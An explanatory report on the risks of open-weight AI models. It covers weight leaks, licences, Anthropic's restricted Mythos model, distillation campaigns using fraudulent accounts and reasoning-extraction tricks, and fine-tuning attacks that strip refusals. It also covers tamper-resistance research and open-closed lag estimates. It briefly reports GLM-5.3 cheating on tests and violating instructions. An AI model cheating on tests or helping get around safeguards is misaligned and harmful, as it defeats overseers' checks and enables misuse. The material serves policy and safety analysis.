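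Models also leak from smaller groups of users. In January 2024, a model with 70 billion weights appeared on Hugging Face under the name "miqu". Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of one of its early-access customers had leaked a compressed copy of an old Mistral model. The copy contained a watermark that could help Mistral trace the leak but not retrieve the file.

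A developer that gives nobody the weights can still lose them to theft. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood listed economic theft and espionage among the methods that Chinese companies and state-backed operatives use against American AI developers. Insiders are a particular problem because they already have access to the building and the systems. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions a former Google engineer whom the Justice Department indicted in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets, though not a finished model's weights, and sharing those secrets with two Chinese companies.

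People can also recover a small part of a model through its API. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reconstructed the last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20 from the probabilities the API returned. OpenAI changed the API in response. A single layer is of little use for running a model, so losing one is far less serious than leaking a checkpoint.

### Licences

A licence applies to everyone who downloads a model, but usually nobody checks who they are. BLOOM, the multilingual model with 176 billion weights that volunteers released in July 2022, came with a Responsible AI License (RAIL) that forbids certain uses, such as giving medical advice or spreading falsehoods to harm people. Anyone who passes on BLOOM or a modified version must impose the same restrictions. The licence also reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but this is hard to do when the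 model is running on somebody else's computer.

Meta's licence for Llama 2 and its successors forbids military use, among other things, and requires the largest technology companies to ask for separate permission. If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence and demand that they delete the files. But Meta has to find out about the breach and then sue in a court whose orders the user will obey. Researchers linked to the Chinese military allegedly used a Llama model despite the ban, and *Beyond the Binary* cites this as evidence that such terms are often hard to enforce.

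It is also unclear whether copyright covers weights, since a training program sets the numbers rather than a person. If copyright doesn't apply, the licence is only a contract, and somebody who got the file from a third party may never have agreed to it.

Moonshot's licence for K3 mainly concerns money and attribution. Besides the separate agreement for large hosting businesses, it requires large consumer products to credit the model, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. These terms are easier to enforce than BLOOM's because a large company offering K3 to the public is easy to find and has assets to lose, while a spammer running a model on rented chips may be anonymous and have nothing worth suing for.

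### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos was a general-purpose model, but it was very good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break in. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks Mythos found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, nearly all without human guidance.

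One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without finding the problem. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

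Anthropic restricted the model to Project Glasswing, a programme intended to let defenders fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Its 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws, and they agreed to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Participants used the model through Anthropic's API or three cloud platforms and never received the weights.

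The restriction had outside support in Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). It also produced more than OpenAI's delay of GPT-2. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Finding flaws protects people only once they are fixed, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and patching had become the bottleneck. It was also extending access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements.

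In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release such abilities generally. A week later, on 9 June, it released a model of this class to the public. According to mythos.one, a website about the models, the public got Fable 5, which passed high-risk requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, while trusted partners got Mythos 5, which did not have those safeguards in some areas.

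Anthropic had said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. Sending all risky requests to a weaker model avoids much of that problem, though it also gives defenders worse help, so the release contradicts Anthropic's earlier position less than it seems to. Vetting then became a way to restore access to the full model for people with a good reason to use it.

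Three days later, a US export-control order took both models offline for 18 days. Anthropic kept the same split when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. Organisations wanting Mythos 5.1 had to apply through Project Glasswing, through a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals, or through a life-sciences programme run with the US government. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* reports that only US organisations could get access as of September, although the June expansion had covered many countries. On 6 October Anthropic divided the Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into the Specialized Access tier.

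### Did other models reproduce what Mythos could do?

*Model Panic*, a July 2026 essay from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, argues that the perimeter around Mythos "didn't hold long". It grants that nobody broke the model out of Project Glasswing, but claims that the capability spread anyway. Within weeks, according to the essay, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle had comparable results on the same software from older, publicly available models, which it describes as open-weight models working in parallel. Aisle compared this to sending many competent detectives to cover all the ground, instead of relying on a single genius to pick the right spot.

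These results are weaker evidence than they sound, because Anthropic had already announced which programs contained flaws and published details of some of them. Aisle isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had described and asked small models to analyse it. Recognising a flaw in a short passage is much easier than finding it in a large program, mostly because searching a large program produces many more false alarms. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious flaw. A model that recognises 80% of the flawed functions but wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones would produce 8 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones.

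Aisle's approach of searching for flaws with many mediocre models could still succeed if the flaws they report are easy to check. For some flaws, software can run the program with a suspicious input and detect whether it crashes, so the models could test thousands of guesses without a person reading them. That would make limiting access to Mythos less valuable, even if no single open model equalled it. But the approach would have to work on flaws nobody has yet described, and an attacker would also need working exploits, which Mythos often wrote by itself.

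The R Street Institute also cites a report by the Japanese company Sakana AI that its own product, Fugu, which coordinates several models, matched Mythos and Fable. Stronger evidence comes from GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, released on 13 June. Within weeks, security researchers found that it performed about as well as leading US models on tests of finding flaws, and users of Russian-language forums were discussing how to remove its safeguards. Those tests do not show that GLM 5.2 could match Mythos's record on real software, but anyone could download it about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

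The limit on Mythos itself seems to have held better. In its September report, Anthropic wrote that none of the misuse it had found involved Fable or Mythos-class models, except for one distillation case. Anthropic was assessing its own controls and could report only what it had detected. It had designed the programme as a head start, although the R Street Institute treats the spread of similar abilities as a failure of the programme. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. If that forecast was right, the restriction allowed only a few months for patching.

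### Distillation through the front door

Distillation lets a rival copy a hosted model's skills without a leak or theft. Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to build competing models, and the company does not sell access in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of getting around both rules by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot accounted for 3.4 million of the exchanges, and MiniMax for most of the rest.

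The companies reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access and spread the requests over many accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. A single request for help with data analysis looks innocent, so Anthropic searched for large numbers of similar requests from coordinated accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

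Other developers had similar complaints. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack using 100,000 queries to Gemini. It also quotes an April memo in which the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against US models.

The dispute intensified after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. On 21 July a Moonshot executive, Huang Zhenxin, denied accusations of distillation and credited K3's improvement to the company's own architecture. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable." China's embassy in Washington called his comments "entirely unfounded". CNN, cited by ComplexDiscovery, reported that several AI researchers doubted there had been enough time between Fable 5's release and K3's completion for distillation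 on the scale Kratsios alleged.

The dates support those researchers' view. Fable 5 was available to the public from 9 to 12 June and again from about 30 June, so Moonshot had at most around 19 days of ordinary access before it announced K3. Pretraining a model of K3's size takes far longer. Fine-tuning can be quick, though, as it was for s1. Even if K3 needed vastly more fine-tuning, Moonshot could have trained it on some of Fable's answers near the end. Fable is therefore unlikely to have been the main source of K3's abilities, but a smaller contribution is possible.

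In September Anthropic (2026) published much more detail, mostly about its Opus models. It wrote that Moonshot had secretly forwarded some Kimi customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, the vast majority of them to Opus. This is strong evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude, but much weaker evidence for Kratsios's claim about Fable.

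Anthropic's figures for five Chinese companies cover different periods, so the daily averages are easier to compare than the totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
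| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The companies particularly wanted the reasoning Claude writes before an answer, because a student model learns more from worked steps than from the answer alone. Anthropic tried to protect this text by sending customers a coded reference that its servers could later use to look up the reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into readable text. Another company tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different trick, and then made wider use of the few that worked.

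Stronger safeguards deterred at least one attempt to collect a model's skills. Zhipu tried to collect Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's best model, which its staff chose because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. Zhipu could therefore still get similar material from a less protected model.

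Nobody has established how much distillation improved the Chinese models. On 8 September, three US agencies named six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, in a joint advisory. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development strategy. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to the February accusation, treats the size of the benefit as the core question. The number of exchanges a company collected doesn't show how much its model improved. Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it competes with these companies and argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting their access to chips.

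Anthropic had been adding countermeasures all year. It tightened checks on education, research and startup accounts, trained classifiers to recognise extraction, and required suspicious users to verify their identity. It replaced Claude's full reasoning with summaries. With Fable 5.1, it stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to extract the hidden reasoning.

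Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes the same result as a 10- to 100-fold fall in the number of reasoning tokens extracted. The figure depends on Anthropic's ability to recognise distillers, so if some of them learned to look like ordinary customers, the measured fall would be larger than the real one.

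Even the full 99% reduction might leave a rival with useful material. Moonshot, which averaged 250,000 exchanges a day, would still collect 2,500 a day, more than twice as many examples as the Stanford team used for s1. Copying a broad range of skills takes far more data than that, but in Anthropic's experiments, fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected produced large gains in coding and reasoning. The new safeguards also don't affect transcripts that companies saved before October or models already trained on them, some of which anyone can download.

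## What can still be controlled after the weights are public?

A company that hosts a model can protect it with filters, monitoring and account bans, but a downloaded copy comes with only the safeguards its developer trained into the weights, mainly refusals of harmful requests.

Developers can publish filters alongside a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia among the companies that have done so. It also notes that anyone running the model can easily turn the filters off. Tse and colleagues still think filters are worth publishing because they prevent some accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give other companies a starting point for their own products.

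Trained refusals are weak protection too, because inexpensive further training can remove them. A company can even weaken them by accident when fine-tuning a model on harmless text. Researchers have therefore tried to make safeguards last, either by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start or by training the model to resist later changes.

### Filtering the training data

Fine-tuning cannot recover knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They trained one on ordinary text and others on the same text with material related to biological weapons removed.

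The full filter had two stages. First, software searched every document for a list of terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 biology documents. This search flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents. A small classifier then separated the worrying documents among these from ordinary biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, including a lot of harmless science.

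The researchers measured dangerous knowledge indirectly, with multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless biology. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, when guessing should score 25%, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and reasoning.

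The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens over 10,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. The models still resisted relearning it, and did so for more than ten times longer than models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a finished model's internal calculations on dangerous subjects.

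O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much. Each run took about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour, and someone who can pay that can probably pay ten times as much. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power. The collection they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make, and it was only a harmless stand-in. A collection about real weapons would require rarer expertise, and people with that expertise would need the model's help less.

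### What filtering cannot prevent

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude write questions from 1,000 biology abstracts, and tested the models with and without the abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods work better together. But no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract.

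It is unclear how much this matters in practice. If a web search can find the answer, a person could read it without the model. But a model can explain a difficult paper or combine several, which a novice may be unable to do. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and a model that lacks knowledge of a field may also be worse at searching it. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

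Filtering training data works better for some harms than others. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a developer can remove most of those documents. Toxic language and a willingness to go along with harmful requests don't depend on precise facts, and earlier studies found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. Cybersecurity is also hard to filter because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers, so a filter could make the model less useful to both.

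The researchers also tried adding false information about the dangerous subjects to the training text. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the biology questions, perhaps because even false biology improved their guesses.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half. On biology, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. This is good evidence that halving the data achieves little, but much weaker evidence about removing nearly all of it, since a model can probably learn a fact from half as many repetitions.

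The *Deep Ignorance* result looks like the best evidence for a lasting safeguard, although it comes from small models that were weaker than others of their size. A larger model might infer some of the facts filtered out of its training data from the text that remains.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can't filter the training data of a model they have already trained, so other researchers have tried to protect finished models. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced the best-known method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). TAR first disrupts the model's internal representation of dangerous subjects, then simulates attempts to restore this knowledge through fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that these attempts fail.

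Tamirisa and colleagues called TAR the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks they had tried. They tested it against 28 attacks, nearly all of them variations on fine-tuning, and originally claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. In the version of the paper published in 2025, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated some of the original tests on TAR and a related method, RepNoise, using the developers' own models and code. For RepNoise, they changed only the order of the training examples and ran each attack five times. The published results fell within the range they found, so the developers had reported them accurately. But in two settings, the most successful of the five runs made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected original. TAR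 had the same weakness, and other small changes to the tests also made both defences look much worse.

An average result is misleading because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 67% for five attempts and 89% for ten. Someone who has downloaded the model can keep trying without anyone noticing the failures.

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims, like the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Casper and colleagues found that the inventors of defences often report that they resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them.

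A larger comparison, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, and scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that agrees to everything but has lost its abilities is of little use to a criminal. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it.

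TAR lowered the worst score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.12, but it also cut the model's general knowledge score from about 45% to 18% before anyone attacked it. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most of it came from wrong answers. Few people would choose a model damaged this badly, particularly when the undefended version is free.

The defences did better against weaker attacks. In a short fine-tuning run where only 2% of the examples were harmful, the Booster method cut one Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Tamper-resistant training may therefore be useful against accidents or people who make little effort. Hossain and colleagues tested only defences that train a model to refuse, so their results are not evidence against filtering.

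With enough data and computing power, somebody can undo any safeguard in the weights, so a defence can only make removal harder. An undated forum essay, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, adds that removal will become easier if attackers can get a capable model to do the engineering for them. A safeguard that holds on release day may therefore be easier to remove a year later.

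### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that the model's safeguards would fail and measured what an attacker could then do with it. OpenAI focused on the larger version and imagined a skilled group that had millions of dollars' worth of computing but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. Its researchers trained one copy to stop refusing requests, then trained others to be as capable as possible at biology and at breaking into computer systems.

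Testing only the released version of a model is not enough. On questions about the stages of making a biological threat, one released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after harmful training it scored above OpenAI's estimate for human experts. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The researchers compared the gpt-oss model retrained for biology with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. A model at that level could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two models were about equal on average.

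The retrained gpt-oss was generally the best open-weight model at biology, though often not by much. It beat DeepSeek's R1 by about 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests, even when R1 could search the web. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what people could already download.

Harmful training made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model already complied with the test requests, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a good approach too early. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. GLM 5.2's results in mid-2026 showed that this finding was soon out of date.

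This kind of test can show that a model is dangerous but can't prove that it is safe. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who made the same point about AI safety tests in general to the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026. OpenAI's researchers found a minimum for what an attacker could achieve, and a better attacker might achieve more. They admit that their training dataset was small and their software tools were simple, and they didn't try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

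OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss adds little capability beyond other open-weight models is more convincing because OpenAI didn't give those models the same harmful training. It therefore probably underestimated them and overestimated gpt-oss's advance over them. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. Two models with the same test scores can carry different risks, because OpenAI can ban an o3 user but has no control over somebody running gpt-oss privately.

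OpenAI was judging its own product, but it did publish the results. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release.

### What hosting platforms can do

After a developer publishes a model, the sites that distribute it can still remove the files or restrict who downloads them. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI YouTuber, uploaded a model called GPT-4chan to Hugging Face. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model from EleutherAI, on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is full of racist and sexist abuse. He had also let bots running the model post tens of thousands of messages on the board.

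Hugging Face first left GPT-4chan up with warnings and disabled the tool for trying it on the page. After further criticism, it blocked downloads. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times, and copies remained available through BitTorrent and the Internet Archive. The block made the model harder to find by accident, but anyone who wanted it could still get it. GPT-J and the collection of posts used to make GPT-4chan were also public, so a programmer could have made a similar model.

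Platforms now have a much larger problem. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that researchers have found others made for malicious tasks. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. So modified models are easy to get, and some are used to do serious harm. But the number of modified text models doesn't measure how many people use them for crime, because some users just want fiction or medical answers without needless refusals.

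Hugging Face and similar sites struggle to find all the models that break their rules. A modified model may have a new name and a description that omits its origin. Tse and colleagues note that people who upload modified versions don't reliably keep the original restrictions on use. Researchers can sometimes work out a model's ancestry from its weights, but doing this across Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons. Merging several models makes their ancestry even harder to trace.

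Companies that run models for customers have more control than sites that only share files, because they can check who their customers are and watch for abuse. This control matters most for the largest models. One skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, but most people would still need rented chips or a willing host to run a modified model as large as Kimi K3.

### Which defences remain unproven

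Casper and colleagues published a list of 16 open technical problems in March 2026. It covers safeguards from choosing training data to tracing models after release.

| Area | Number of problems | What researchers have yet to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 3 | Which harms filtering prevents, whether it works in many languages and at larger scales, and whether models can infer what is missing |
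| Tamper-resistant training | 3 | How to make safeguards last without damaging the model, change its beliefs reliably, or stop it using harmful information in a prompt |
| Tests of tampering | 4 | Which attacks a standard test should include, how to find the strongest attacks and defences, and how to check thousands of models |
| Staged deployment | 3 | Whether developers can keep part of a model secret at an acceptable speed, or usefully lock it with hardware or encryption |
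| Tracing models | 3 | How to mark models durably, trace their ancestry across a whole platform, and cheaply prove how a developer trained them |

Staged deployment would give a developer more control before it publishes the full weights. For example, the developer could let people download most of a model and keep the remaining layers on its own servers. But the user's computer and the server would have to exchange data for every token, which is slow, and users might be able to reconstruct the withheld layers. Encryption that lets people run a model without reading its weights currently works for models with tens of millions of weights, while K3 has 2.8 trillion.

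Ordinary staged release is easier. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 before giving wider access through an API. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Developers have reported little use of most of these defences. Casper and colleagues examined the documents for ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six organisations mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing for tampering, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged deployment or ways of tracing the model. Some developers may have used these methods without reporting them, in which case outsiders can't test them.

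## How long does withholding a model keep its capabilities scarce?

Withholding a model keeps its capabilities scarce only until someone else publishes the weights of a model that matches them. Shevlane put that delay at four to seven months for GPT-2. Training a leading model now costs thousands of times more, yet most estimates of the delay in 2026 fall between three and seven months. Estimates based on general tests tend to be shorter than those based on hacking tests.

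### Turning scores into months

Most estimates convert a difference in test scores into a length of time. If $O(t)$ is the best score of any open-weight model by date $t$, and $C(s)$ is the best score of any closed model by date $s$, then

$$\text{lag}(t) = t - \min\{s : C(s) \ge O(t)\}.$$

The lag of open-weight models is the number of days since a closed model first scored at least as well as the best open-weight model now available. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. On 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Because the lag grows by a day every day until the next strong open release, a figure from release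 day is a low point.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months, calculated over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 using Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. Edwards and Emberson counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model was significantly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. When they required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. Epoch AI's earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

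Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April, shows how much the rule matters. Epoch AI scores it at 151.6, between GPT-5's 150.0 (August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5 (November 2025). On those scores it was at least five months behind. But its range of uncertainty, 148.4 to 159.3, includes the score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later. The six-month average is probably the better guide to how long a restriction lasts, because the four-month average resolves the uncertainty in open models' favor.

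An open-weight model can also be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable. In June 2026, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open-weight GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 on the same index.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best open models lag the best closed ones by about 4.4 months. The estimate uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a task takes a person. That length doubled every 5.5 months for the best closed models, so they could complete tasks about $2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$ times as long as the best open models could.

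### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can raise a score by training on public questions, or on similar material, without improving the model much elsewhere. Developers of closed models can do this too, so the longer lag on private tests suggests either that open-weight developers do it more or that their models perform worse on unfamiliar problems.

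Some models also cheat on tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which the model violated its instructions. A score based only on final answers would give the model credit for correct answers it got by cheating.

A small gap on benchmarks also doesn't guarantee that people can do the same work with both models. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that no one used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that people pay Anthropic for. "No one" is surely an exaggeration, but the contrast suggests that open models made more practical progress after January 2025 than the benchmarks show.

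The lag also differs by subject. Open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, compared with the four months Edwards and Emberson found for general ability.

The most serious problem with using these estimates to judge a decision to withhold a model is that nearly all of them start from the day a closed model became public. Edwards and Emberson note that the estimates probably understate the gap whenever a company has a better model it has not released. For example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking-capable model it restricted to selected organisations, about two months before Fable 5 became public. An estimate that starts from Fable 5's release omits those two months and any time Anthropic had Mythos to itself before the announcement.

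A developer may also deliberately make the public version of a model weaker on dangerous subjects. Mozilla notes that the Artificial Analysis index scores Fable 5 together with its fallback, the less capable model that handles high-risk requests. An open model can therefore match Fable 5's score on the index and still lack the abilities that Anthropic withheld.

### Kimi K3 and the government hacking tests

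Government tests of models' hacking ability avoid some of these problems, because the testers write many of their own tasks and can get closed models with the safeguards turned off. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the lag in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

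AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those requiring ten years' experience. Models got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier. The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far through the attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier.

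The difference between four and seven months may be real, since the network attack requires a model to follow a plan for much longer. But AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had only a few such networks and could not tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or the ability to plan. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up to maximise their performance.

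Open models were cheaper to run. One attempt at the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. However, V4-Pro usually stalled early, and more attempts may not get it past the step where it fails.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. On general tests, it was close to the best closed models. Raschka estimates that it was 95 days behind when the weights came out, level with the best model publicly available on 23 April, the day GPT-5.5 was released. In Mozilla's 1 September snapshot, the best open model was only three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index.

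K3 did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that AISI ran with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript software and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
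|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the US average on ExploitBench. The test's most severe result is an attack that runs any code the attacker chooses. The leading US models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 achieved it for none.

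K3 completed the whole simulated network attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the best closed models. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once somebody gave it a way in. A 10% success rate is still a concern because an attacker can try many companies, but the simulated network had no defenders watching for failed attempts.

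A month before these results, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had closed the gap. K3's failure at the hardest stage suggests that this claim was premature, though by the end of August it was much closer to true.

On 14 August Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and planned to release the weights two weeks later. Z.AI had trained the model specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, but trailed both on ExploitBench. A developer can evidently shorten the lag in one skill by concentrating on it, without catching up in general.

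In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was good at building complete attacks without human help. If so, it took a little under five months for an open model to gain the ability that Anthropic had restricted. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has an interest in warning people about Z.AI's models. Still, the finding means Anthropic's own restriction kept the ability scarce only briefly, which is awkward for Anthropic to admit.

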